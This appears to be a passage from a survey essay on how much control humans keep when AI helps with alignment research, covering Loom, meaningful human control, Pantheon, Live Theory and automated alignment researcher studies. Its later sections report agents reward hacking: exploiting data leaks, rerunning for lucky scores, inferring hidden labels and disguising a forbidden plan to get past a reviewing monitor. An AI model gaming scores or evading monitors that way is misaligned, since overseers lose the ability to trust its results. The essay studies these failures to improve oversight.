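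The score is a poor guide to control, though it is a sensible way to judge whether someone wrote their own essay. If a model polishing a researcher's draft drops the word "not" from the last sentence, it reverses the conclusion but hardly changes the score. Xie and colleagues warn against equating informational contribution with originality, and note that selecting and editing a model's output may be a significant creative contribution.

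### What selection cannot reach

A researcher who only selects among a model's outputs can't pick a passage that the model never offers. Suppose that only one passage in twenty avoids a certain mistake, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of eight passages avoids it is about 34%, so about two times in three, every passage the researcher can choose from contains the mistake.

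The researcher must also recognise the good passage. If they recognise each good one half the time, the chance of finding one falls to about 18%. The chance is much lower if the mistake is attractive, perhaps because the mistaken version is simpler or more confidently worded. A researcher who always prefers a passage with the mistake will choose a correct one only when all eight are correct, which almost never happens. Generating more candidates then makes a correct choice less likely, because there is a greater chance that at least one contains the mistake.

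The 34% also depends on the candidates being independent. They all come from the same model and continue the same text, so they may well make the same mistake. In the extreme case, all the candidates avoid the mistake in one context out of twenty, and none do in the other nineteen. Each candidate still avoids the mistake 5% of the time, but the chance that at least one does is also 5%, whether the researcher generates eight or eight hundred.

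Researchers can get around some of this by writing text themselves. If the model would produce a particular sentence once in a million attempts, a researcher who types that sentence adds about 20 bits, more than six choices among eight outputs could supply. The half-sentences and single words that janus types may therefore matter more than their length suggests. But the researcher has to think of the sentence first, and a blind spot they share with the model affects what they type as well as what they pick.

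The calculation also assumed that the researcher's taste stays fixed, but working with a model may change the researcher's opinions. One commenter on *Cyborgism* described feeling no barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text, much as a video game player stops noticing the controller. janus had experienced this too, and had designed interfaces to encourage it. janus added that seeing several continuations at once weakened the emotional effect of any single one, because each was clearly one of many possibilities. Seeing several may help a researcher keep some distance, but someone who feels no barrier between their thoughts and the text would find it hard to tell which preferences they had before the session.

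### Meaningful human control

Philosophers and lawyers have argued about a similar problem with autonomous weapons, where governments promise to keep a person "in the loop". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) that this is not enough. A person whose only task is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on is in the loop and affects what happens, but has no meaningful control over it. A researcher who clicks on the most fluent of eight continuations is in much the same position.

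They set two necessary conditions. *Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, and would have behaved differently if these had been different. They take the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which someone knows a thing only if they would not have believed it if it had been false. Their example is a program that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies perfectly by looking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a base model can produce a suitably cautious conclusion just because papers in that style usually end cautiously.

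To check for tracking, a research team would have to write down its aims and reasons, change one of them, and see whether the work changes accordingly. It should do this for the whole project as well as for single steps. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) uses a distinction between proximal reasons, such as an intention to send this draft now, and more distant aims. A system can follow the proximal reasons perfectly and still fail the distant aims. In the Loom session, each of the forty picks may be exactly what the researcher wanted at that moment, while the text drifts away from the project's purpose.

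*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may hold them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the same person to meet both conditions. In a laboratory, an engineer might know that the model invents references but consider the argument the lead author's responsibility. The lead author might accept full responsibility for the paper but trust the model too much. Tracing would then fail because neither person both understands the model and accepts responsibility for the paper.

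*The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) applies tracing to philosophy that people write with AI. Writers would log their reasons for individual decisions so that others can inspect what the writers understood and endorsed. A Loom user could log reasons for forty choices, though probably not for the several hundred passages they rejected.

It is less clear how much the person has to understand. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the two conditions to science, holds that tracing fails if one cannot understand, by the standards of the discipline, how the behaviour unfolds. On a strict reading, nobody meets this condition, because nobody can explain in detail why a large language model offered these eight paragraphs and no others. On a more lenient reading, the researcher only has to understand the finished argument.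 That is reasonable for a proof, which contains everything a reader needs to check it, but less so for an overall safety assessment, because the model may have left out the most important fact.

Meaningful human control is also less strict than cyborgism in one way, because nobody has to be closely involved in the work. The relevant reasons can be a designer's or a policy-maker's, and any amount of machinery can separate that person from the outcome. An agent that works alone for a day could meet both conditions while a Loom user who picks every paragraph fails them. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons count and how responsive a system has to be. They also accept that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad goals. Three years later, *Meaningful human control* (2021) noted that there was still no general description of the properties that would put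 tracking and tracing into practice.

### Changing the person or the model

A more direct approach is to change one part of the collaboration and see whether the conclusion changes. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) does this by calculation, using structural causal models, which are sets of equations that describe how each variable depends on the others and on chance events outside the model. An analyst can alter one person's action, hold the chance events fixed, and recalculate the outcome. No one has such equations for a researcher writing with a language model, so a team would have to rerun the sessions with that part changed.

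| What the team changes | What a different conclusion suggests | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random draws | Chance played a large part | A few repeats can miss a rare outcome |
| The researcher | The person's aims or judgement mattered | Researchers from one field may share assumptions |
| The model | The range of suggestions mattered | Models with similar training may share a blind spot |
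| The choices, by picking at random | Selection mattered | The person's opening text still shapes every run |

The team needs the repeats with nothing changed, because small differences early in a text can grow into large ones later. Suppose the same researcher and model reach a conclusion in six sessions out of ten, and a second researcher reaches it in five out of ten with the same model. A single comparison might have made the choice of researcher look decisive, but these numbers show no clear difference. (Real researchers also remember their earlier sessions, so the team would need several similar people for each condition, and many hours of their time.)

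The test can also mislead when either of two causes would be enough on its own. If the researcher and the model both lean towards the same conclusion, replacing either one changes nothing, so the test seems to show that neither mattered. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes a measure of responsibility that deals with this. It counts the smallest number *N* of other changes that would make a person's action decisive, and assigns that person a responsibility of 1/(*N* + 1). Here the team would have to change the model first, so *N* is 1 and the researcher's responsibility is one half.

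Douer and Meyer found this measure too limited for designing systems, because it is deterministic and covers only a single known case. Their own measure uses information theory to estimate the person's unique share in determining outcomes, averaged over many cases. They found that this share is often low even when the person has major functions, and concluded that policies of keeping people in the loop are misleading. But a reviewer who approves 999 sound experiments and stops one dangerous one contributes very little on average, even though that one refusal may be the reason for having a reviewer. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) later added measures for a single past event, including how reasonable the person's action was.

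A counterfactual test can also look for steering by the model. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A team could tell a model in some sessions that the researcher will act on its text, and in others that the researcher will delete it. If the suggestions differ systematically, the model may be doing more than continuing the text. But this is weak evidence, since a base model might also write differently because the two openings resemble different kinds of document.

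These tests all measure influence, but in empirical research a good conclusion should depend mainly on the facts. If the data are clear, any competent researcher may reach the same result with any decent model, and this doesn't mean people have lost control. The team therefore also has to give the same researcher and model a set of results for which the opposite conclusion is correct. If they still write the original conclusion, it came from the model's habits or the researcher's expectations, and the forty careful choices did not correct it. This test requires someone to know the right answer beforehand, and nobody knows the right answer for an overall safety assessment.

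## Later tools for thinking together with a model

In Loom, the model writes nearly all the text and the person chooses among its passages. In most later tools for close collaboration, the person does the writing. The model asks questions, comments on notes or maps the argument, and the researcher decides how to respond. Researchers who write their own arguments can include things the model would never have offered, which selection alone doesn't allow. But the model still affects what they think about next, and there is very little evidence on whether their conclusions improve.

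### Why models helped more with code than with concepts

Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical and philosophical side of alignment, found language models useful for programming but nearly useless for alignment theory. In *LLMs for Alignment Research* (Demski, 2024), Demski points out that the two tasks are quite similar, since both turn an ordinary description into something formal, either a program or a set of axioms. When the code was bad, Demski could keep pointing out problems until it worked. In conversations about alignment, Claude mostly agreed enthusiastically and summarised Demski's own points, and its attempts at more structured reasoning were usually wrong.

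Demski wasn't sure why. Models have probably seen much less mathematical philosophy than code, and the philosophy may be harder. Models also tend to help beginners more than experts, so the contrast might only show that Demski is a better safety researcher than programmer. Code is also much easier to check than an argument.

These were one person's impressions, mostly of versions before Claude 3, and Demski reported no systematic experiments. The results may also have depended on how Demski used the models, which was to type many pages of loose thoughts and skim the replies. One commenter had no success with long conversations but got good results from asking a single question and rephrasing it several times. Models have also improved since then, as Claude's success in Anthropic's brainstorming interview suggests.

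Demski's criticism of how companies design assistants has held up better. His brother once told Bing's chatbot that he was thinking about making a role-playing game, and it replied with a list of sensible but generic advice. He already had a specific game in mind and hadn't finished explaining it, so it would have been more helpful to ask what kind of game he wanted. Demski thinks companies favour replies like the chatbot's partly because they are easier to train. A model can learn to make whole pictures from a collection of finished ones, but it needs more complicated data to learn to help with a picture in progress.

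The post sketches a tool that would let a researcher correct an assistant in detail, instead of pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button:

1. The researcher highlights the part of a reply that is wrong.
2. The model suggests several corrections, and the researcher picks one or writes another.
3. The model drafts amendments to its "constitution", the written principles that guide its replies, so that it would catch the same problem in future.
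4. The researcher sees examples of what the chosen amendment would change, and revises it until the effect is right.

The preview in the last step matters because small changes can have wide effects. Demski noticed that Claude kept proposing Constitutional AI, the method Anthropic had used to train it, as the solution to whatever alignment problem they were discussing. Demski believed that Anthropic had only meant to teach Claude some facts about itself. A researcher who thinks through problems with a model needs a way to find out whether it favours a particular theory.

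Demski also objected to treating an automated alignment researcher as the goal. A team whose whole approach to alignment is to speed up alignment work with AI can easily lose track of what that work is. Demski therefore proposed pairing the engineers who build the tools with safety researchers who already have their own approach, so that humans would keep setting the direction. One commenter thought this still amounted to building generally useful AI and having the good guys use it first. Demski replied that feedback from safety researchers would mainly make the tools more helpful for safety research, but accepted the objection to a related idea, training models to work with theorem-proving software.

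### Pantheon: the model prompts the person

*Pantheon Interface* (NicholasKees, 2024) presents a working tool from the cyborgism project. The user types thoughts one at a time, as in a diary, and AI characters called *daemons* respond with comments and questions. NicholasKees advises users to focus on their own writing rather than wait for replies. The AI is meant to prompt users to think of things they otherwise wouldn't have. The post suggests that the app is at worst a rubber duck, the toy to which programmers explain problems aloud.

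The app picks a daemon at random for each comment, unless the user asks for one by name. The daemon receives the user's thoughts up to that point, but no earlier comments from any daemon, including itself. A chat model then works through a series of prompts. In the default daemons, the first prompt produces a long list of possible responses and later ones narrow it to the one the user sees. Users can rewrite these prompts, create their own daemons, and branch their notes when they reach a dead end.

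Hiding the comments also limits drift of the kind that can build up in Loom, because a daemon's idea influences later daemons only if the user finds it worth typing out.

The narrowing step gives some of that control back to the model. One user read the hidden lists and found many of the discarded questions better than the ones the daemons had chosen. The prompts favoured surprising responses, so obvious follow-up questions ranked low, even when they were what the user needed. NicholasKees had noticed the same problem, and explained that the daemons kept giving the same canned replies without the emphasis on surprise. Users can click on a comment to see everything the model considered, though doing so every time would go against the advice to keep writing.

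Pantheon uses base models much less than its designers had intended. They wrote prompts that gave base models interesting personalities, but the models produced nonsense as soon as they were given a user's notes, which looked nothing like the prompt. Pantheon now uses a base model only to predict the user's next thought. This is a problem for the original case for cyborgism, which relied on base models.

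Seven named people gave feedback on the app, and the designers used it themselves for brainstorming, journals and work logs. They found it especially helpful for starting on an empty page and for keeping a train of thought going. Nobody compared the results with the same people's writing in an ordinary text editor.

### Live Theory: one insight, many definitions

Pantheon gives the researcher better notes, at most. Live Theory deals with what happens to an idea later, when other people want to use it. Sahil introduced the approach in 2024 in the edited transcript of a talk, and calls the wider set of interfaces it would need "Live Machinery".

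Researchers usually generalise an idea by putting what its different uses have in common into one definition. In *Live Conversational Threads*, Adiga (2025) argues that this loses too much for a concept like deception, which has no good candidate for a single definition. Under Live Theory, researchers would instead keep the informal insight and have AI turn it into a different formal definition for each use. For example, someone who studies a model's internal workings would get a different definition from someone who designs behavioural tests.

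Sahil's funding page for the *Autostructures* workshop describes a near future in which AI is widely adopted but only mildly creative. Models have since become much better at mathematics, which makes it easier to produce definitions, but somebody still has to judge whether they capture the intended insight.

The workshop raised $8,555 of the $17,815 it sought. A larger project followed at AI Safety Camp in 2025. Groundless, the group that continues this work, reports that about 20 people built eight prototype interfaces there. Three teams then carried on with their own prototypes, including Adiga's tool, Live Conversational Threads.

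The tool listens to a research conversation and draws it as a graph, in which each node summarises one thread and the links show how the threads relate. When people sense that they have made progress, they can mark the point aloud or in the interface. Later, a reader who wants to use the marked idea describes their own research, and a model writes a formal version of the idea to suit it. In Adiga's demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.7 produced a diagram of causes and effects, another model wrote a mathematical proof, and a third used the proof to generate a version that the proof checker Lean verified.

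Lean can check that a proof follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe what the people in the room meant. Adiga acknowledges that relevance becomes very important once AI generates the formal work, and points to a separate project, Live Discernment, that deals with it. Adiga quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on experts who reason by intuition and then translate the result, "possibly incorrectly", into formal language. In Live Theory, a model translates the result instead, so the person with the intuition may never see any errors.

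People tested the prototype at two retreats, one on AI alignment in Ooty, India, and one run by the research organisation PIBBSS. Adiga thanks them but reports no results from the tests.

### A half-formed argument about deception

An example makes the difference between Pantheon and Live Conversational Threads clearer. Suppose a researcher believes that deceiving means saying something one thinks is false. On that definition, a tool that could read a model's beliefs from its internal activity would catch every deception. The argument is flawed because a model can also mislead people with true statements.

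In Pantheon, the researcher types this argument as three short thoughts. A daemon responding to the third might generate ten questions, including "How would you check what the model believes?" and "Could a model deceive you without saying anything false?" It shows the question about deception because it is more surprising. The researcher imagines an AI agent that reports ten passed safety tests and leaves out three failed ones, and types that as the next thought, so they have found the flaw in the argument and described it in their own words. The question about checking beliefs stays hidden unless they click on the comment, though it may raise the bigger problem.

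With Live Conversational Threads, the researcher talks the argument over with two colleagues. The graph shows one thread about false statements and another about misleading omissions, and the researcher marks the second. The colleagues then ask for versions that suit their own work. The model might give them these:

- **For studying internals:** a statement *s* is deceptive if the model itself gives it a low probability, P_model(*s*) < 0.5.
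- **For behavioural tests:** a statement *s* is deceptive if hearing it makes the reader less likely to believe a relevant truth *t*, P_reader(*t* | *s*) < P_reader(*t*).

The agent's report of ten passed tests is true, so the model might give it a probability of 0.99, and the first definition finds nothing wrong. Let *t* be the fact that the system has a serious flaw. If the report lowers the reader's probability for *t* from 30% to 10%, the second definition counts it as deceptive. (It would also count an honest report that misled the reader by accident.)

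The first definition has lost the insight that the researcher marked, though both definitions look tidy and a proof about either could pass Lean. If the two colleagues publish their results as studies of deception, readers may take them for two pieces of evidence about the same thing. Adiga would reply, fairly, that no single definition of deception was available anyway, but somebody then has to keep track of which results are about the same thing.

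### Mapping conversations and testing arguments

Other designers have built similar tools for classrooms and public debate. The MIT Center for Constructive Communication's *Anthology* turns recorded conversations into interactive maps. It transcribes the audio, identifies the speakers and arranges what they said into questions, responses and narrative threads. People who missed the conversation can record a response, which the tool adds to the map.

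*Guided Sensemaking* (Bhatia, Parent and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tool that questions an argument while someone is writing it. An organiser sets the topic and a participant writes a first draft. One AI agent returns questions, sometimes with references, and another draws the draft's claims and evidence as a graph. The participant can revise the text or ignore the questions, but can't chat with the agent. Once they submit the text, another agent adds it to a group graph and merges claims that look nearly the same.

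Bhatia and colleagues write that users "never lose agency", since they always choose the wording of their posts. Their own example shows where this might fail. A student writes that collaborative documents can be very confusing, especially spreadsheets with many rows and columns. The graph records the claim as "Collaborative editing is confusing", which drops "can be" and the mention of spreadsheets. The student's text hasn't changed, but a classmate who reads only the graph will see a stronger claim than the student made.

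*AI for Human Reasoning for Rationalists* (2026) recommends choosing which tools to build by starting with the parts of human reasoning that are in bad shape and only then asking what software might help, whether or not it looks like an AI agent. It also suggests going through an important decision step by step, asking what people observe, how they make sense of it, how they decide and what they can do. For an overall safety assessment, the weak step might be noticing that ten studies share an assumption. A useful tool would then list each study's assumptions, a clerical job that a person could check.

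The post contrasts this approach with cyborgism, which it describes as closer to a bet on a few people greatly improving their own thinking. It also warns that better reasoning tools could help the wrong people, for example by making it easier for a small group to collude. The Future of Life Foundation had already funded pilot projects of this kind through its 2025 *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship*, which offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve weeks of work.

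The designs with a definite way of working compare as follows:

| Design | Sets the question | Writes | Chooses | Trials with users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demski's feedback tool | Researcher | Researcher and model, in conversation | Researcher, correction by correction | None, a proposal |
| Pantheon | Researcher, though daemons suggest new ones | Researcher | Model picks the comment, researcher decides whether to use it | Informal feedback |
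| Live Conversational Threads | People in the conversation | Model writes the summaries and definitions | People mark the insights, readers supply the context | Tests at two retreats |
| Guided Sensemaking | Organiser | Participant writes the text, model draws the graph | Participant decides on revisions, model merges claims | None, evaluation planned |

### Whether a good session leads to a good conclusion

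People can enjoy thinking with a tool that doesn't improve their conclusions. Thane Ruthenis, a commentator quoted on Willison's blog, enjoyed reading some of the summaries written by Deep Research, an AI tool that produces reports. They seemed full of information, but Ruthenis later decided that most of it was "slop", work that looks good but isn't. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (Demski, 2025) calls it plausible that disaster is most likely to come from slop rather than from scheming AI. If so, a tool that makes weak arguments feel finished could do real damage.

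Comments from simulated people can contain invented evidence. In *Virtual Comments*, Gwern considers having a model write reader comments on a draft. If the prompt asks for the kind of comment that readers rate highly, the model tends to add strong evidence, because good comments often contain it. A simulated expert might claim to have tried the method a hundred times without success when nobody had tried it at all. Gwern wants such comments clearly labeled and collapsed at the bottom of the page. A daemon that only asks questions is less likely to invent evidence, but Pantheon's daemons can also make statements.

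The designers' main answer is to leave the thinking to the person. Adiga blames passivity on using models to get answers, and wants the AI to stay in the background. Bhatia and colleagues cite a survey in which workers with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, so they give people questions and a pause before posting. This is sensible, but questions also direct attention. A researcher who spends an afternoon on a daemon's clever question may neglect a more important question, even if they write every word themselves.

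Bhatia and colleagues cite two studies that offer some evidence from related tools. Nomura and colleagues found that people who brainstormed with AI agents each produced more ideas and felt less hesitant than people in human-only groups. Guo and colleagues found that students argued better after debating with chatbots. Both results are encouraging, but producing more ideas doesn't make them correct, and someone who argues well can still defend a false conclusion.

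Sahil and Demski, who are both involved in Live Theory, have debated whether better interfaces would bring a rapid gain in ability or self-destructive "wireheading", which means chasing a rewarding signal instead of the thing it stands for. Groundless lists a recording of the debate.

A small trial could test part of this. Researchers would receive arguments about deception, each with a known flaw, and work on them in either Pantheon or a plain text editor. The organisers would count how many flaws each group found and how many sound steps it wrongly rejected. This would measure whether Pantheon helps researchers find mistakes, separately from whether they enjoy the session, but it would provide little evidence about flaws that nobody knows of yet.

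## Handing experiments to AI researchers while people set the goals

Tools like Pantheon leave the writing to the researcher. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) does nearly all the work between the question and the answer, while people decide beforehand what counts as a good score. According to the *Technical primer* published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026, AI systems already propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Whether those people are in control depends mostly on how well they chose the score and whether they can tell a real improvement from a fake one.

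### From a benchmark to a finished method

Before any agent started, Chen and colleagues chose ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, deception and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). They gathered three to five candidate benchmarks for each failure and read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark. They kept a benchmark only if its labels were right and the responses showed the intended behaviour rather than a misunderstanding of the test. For each failure, they also picked a small open model with plenty of room to improve.

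A team of five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on one failure for up to 48 hours:

1. Four other agents surveyed the literature and wrote up each relevant method as a recipe.
2. Each researcher agent read the survey and the team's leaderboard, searched the web and ranked a few candidate methods.
3. The agent described its first choice in a short paper, which the system froze under a permanent identifier.
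4. Monitoring models compared the paper with the code and approved or rejected it. Any later change to the code required a new approval.
5. The agent trained the small model and sent it to a separate evaluator, which returned scores but never the test questions.
6. The agent posted the result and the code to a shared forum. It then started again in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what it had already tried.

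For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement the training had achieved:

share of gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that improves from 0.60 to 0.80 on a benchmark has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Shares of 90%, 40% and 10% have an ordinary average of 47% but a geometric mean of 33%. The score is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't score well by mastering one benchmark and ignoring the others.

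Chen and colleagues then picked the leading method that did best on the benchmark they had hidden from the agents. They tested it further on a larger model and with Petri, an automated auditing tool. Petri is a cleaner test than the hidden benchmark, because they had used that benchmark to choose the method.

### Nine agents on weak-to-strong supervision

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues published an earlier study with a simpler setup. It addressed how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, a problem that may become urgent. *Weak-to-strong supervision* imitates this situation with two models. A weak model labels some examples, and a stronger one learns the task from those labels, mistakes included. In this study, the weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one had four billion, and the main task was to pick the better of two chatbot answers.

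The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75%, and the ceiling is 80%, then the PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or roughly $22 per agent-hour. The comparison is uneven because the agents searched freely for far longer, while the researchers stuck to known methods. But much of the agents' appeal is that running them for 800 hours is cheap.

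Most of the agents' methods were easy to follow. One, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely the weak teacher is to be wrong about each example, combines this with the strong model's predictions from before training, and trains on the resulting probabilities. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps the half of the examples whose labels best match how the strong model groups similar texts. Wen and colleagues found the second method alien, but understanding and checking the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing them would have taken. This supports OpenAI's old premise that evaluating research is easier than producing it, at least for a problem with a numerical answer.

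The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internals or giving some training examples more weight. A second team of nine agents without such directions soon converged on a few approaches. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the second team's final PGR was almost three times the human baseline but well short of the first team's 0.97. Each condition had only one team, but a sentence or two of human direction per agent seems to have helped a lot.

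Across many development runs, Wen and colleagues noticed that agents did worse when given more detailed direction, though they didn't confirm this at full scale. They tried a fixed workflow in which agents had to propose ideas, write a plan, write the code, test it and train. Agents with no workflow did better because they could run a small experiment to check an idea's premise before committing to full training. Giving agents a long list of specific ideas, which Claude had generated in advance, also led to much worse results.

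### How well the winning methods transferred

The figure of 0.97 probably overstates how well the winning method works. Agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so in effect they practised on the test set. To test how much of the gain was real, the researchers applied two of the best methods to mathematics and coding tasks. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not to add or remove parts.

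The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse. It relied heavily on the predictions the strong model could make without training, which were poor for code.

Wen and colleagues also tested one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that their way of eliciting Sonnet's preferences, a single-token choice between A and B, was too crude. Anthropic calls the method in this trial the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the unreliable-witness method, which had a PGR of 0.78. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

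The experiment is strong evidence that agents can quickly search a well-defined space of methods, but much weaker evidence that they found something Anthropic could use.

### Ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,601 methods across the ten failures. For every failure, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In the Petri audits, the trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

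The best method closed 82% of the gap on the deception benchmarks but only about 26% on sycophancy.

Some leaderboard gains also did very little to make models safer. Chen and colleagues audited methods from several points on the leaderboard, scoring them from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-leaderboard method 5.4, and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it reads, the score fell from 8.7 to 2.5 by the middle of the leaderboard and then only to 2.1 for the winner. Four methods per type of failure are too few to show that progress stops halfway up the leaderboard, but a team that reported only leaderboard results would have overstated how much the second half of the search achieved.

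Alongside the gains, all ten reported methods lowered the model's score on a test of following instructions, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. These methods still passed the capability check because, with 200 questions, it could only detect a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

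The paper's claims have become more modest since it first appeared. In the earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner wrote that the methods preserved general capability, which the current version qualifies with "largely". They also wrote that an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", decides whether a fix works. The current version refers instead to pre-specified benchmarks and evaluations, which is a fair correction because fallible humans chose the benchmarks.

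### Thirty ideas from human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers to compare the agents with people. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had published on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea, and their ideas covered seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues implemented every accepted idea faithfully and trained the model three times with each one.

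The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. On three of the seven, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero. But an idea can score zero by failing to improve just one benchmark, because the score is a geometric mean.

The human researchers got one attempt and no feedback. Someone whose idea helped on two benchmarks and failed on a third never found out, so they couldn't fix it. The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods for each failure, and Chen and colleagues don't treat the two results as directly comparable. The agents could win every time without having better ideas, just by trying more of them and learning from the scores.

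For deception, the best human method and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it, using the model's own honest answers as targets. The human researcher concentrated the training on prompts where the model had given in to pressure. The agent added pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything.

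Letting agents build on human ideas tested those ideas more fairly. In 30 new runs, each agent team received one human idea and was told to implement it faithfully, improve it, and abandon it only if something else clearly worked better. In 30 other runs, the agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores. On jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues also gave each of the five agents in a team a different human idea. These teams started with a wider range of methods, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods, and they finished no better than teams without guidance.

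The agents still relied on human ideas, since both groups began with a survey of published research, most of it presumably by people. Across the 60 runs, giving agents one more idea from an experienced researcher, on top of what they had already read, brought no measurable improvement. In a separate experiment on sycophancy, run without internet access, agents with the survey closed 29.4% of the gap and agents without it closed 20.7%, though there was only one run of each kind.

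Wen and colleagues found that different starting directions help, which seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' result. But Wen and colleagues supplied vague hints about a general approach, whereas Chen and colleagues supplied finished proposals. The shared literature survey may also have given Chen and colleagues' agents the variety that Wen and colleagues had to provide by hand. The comparison of 30 runs with 30 is the more reliable of the two results.

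### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In the experiments so far, a strong model improved much weaker ones. A company would more likely want to use its current model to align the next one, which may be more capable. Chen and colleagues tried this on a small scale by having Claude Sonnet 5 train an early checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) of Claude Opus 4.8. Opus scores 158 on a general capabilities index, and Sonnet scores 156.

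Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 datasets and had each trained model audited with Petri for all ten failures together. The winning dataset had only about 2,400 examples, which Sonnet built from simple templates and public datasets. The model trained on it scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

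A gap of seven points is surprisingly small, but the comparison favours Sonnet. The early checkpoint had already received some alignment-relevant training. Sonnet also worked directly on the audit that produced the score, while Anthropic's full training must address many problems outside those ten. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

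The small dataset clearly helps human control because one person could read all 2,400 examples in 40 hours, at a minute each. Nobody could do that with the 300,000 pairs of answers in a published training pipeline that Chen and colleagues use for comparison.

### When agents game the score

Agents in both studies sometimes tried *reward hacking*, raising the score without doing what it was meant to measure. In Wen and colleagues' study, the agents exploited accidental patterns in the data that gave away the answers. They also repeated training and kept the luckiest result, used the scoring service to infer some of the hidden labels, and got answers without learning anything from the weak teacher.

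None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, even though they had put substantial effort into removing such patterns beforehand. When they patched the environment, the agents found new ways around it. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, such as ten submissions across hundreds of hours. Shortcuts were so common in mathematics and coding that the team kept those tasks out of the main search. Some of the shortcuts also worked on test questions from a different source, so a standard test of generalisation would have missed them. Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified the offending entries. It concludes that automated research needs people to inspect the methods and tests that the agents can't tamper with.

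Chen and colleagues had more safeguards and found less cheating. Their monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In two thirds of these cases, the agent had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents built training data that copied a benchmark's format, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewing model. Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

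The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors caught. Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents, checked their code and confirmed the suspected cases, so the agents and monitors may have shared blind spots. Some agents also stated their intentions in their reasoning, which made the cheating easier to detect. Chen and colleagues accept that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent could do more damage.

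The frozen papers guard against the more ordinary problem of explaining a result afterward as though one had expected it. The system attaches each paper unchanged when the score arrives. Medical researchers do something similar when they register a trial's plan before collecting data.

However, freezing the papers doesn't remove luck. Suppose an evaluator scores 150 equally good methods with some random error. On average, the winner will score more than two and a half standard deviations above its true level, even if all 150 papers are honest. The hidden benchmark and the audit are meant to catch this, but they work only if the agents can't access them during the search.

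### Research questions without a ready-made answer

Both AAR studies chose problems that suited automation unusually well. Agents have done much worse on less convenient ones.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as a recent human one that the agents had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Owen and Bye gave Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each and no internet access.

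On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but it also slowed training. After Owen and Bye corrected for the slowdown, the figure fell to 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

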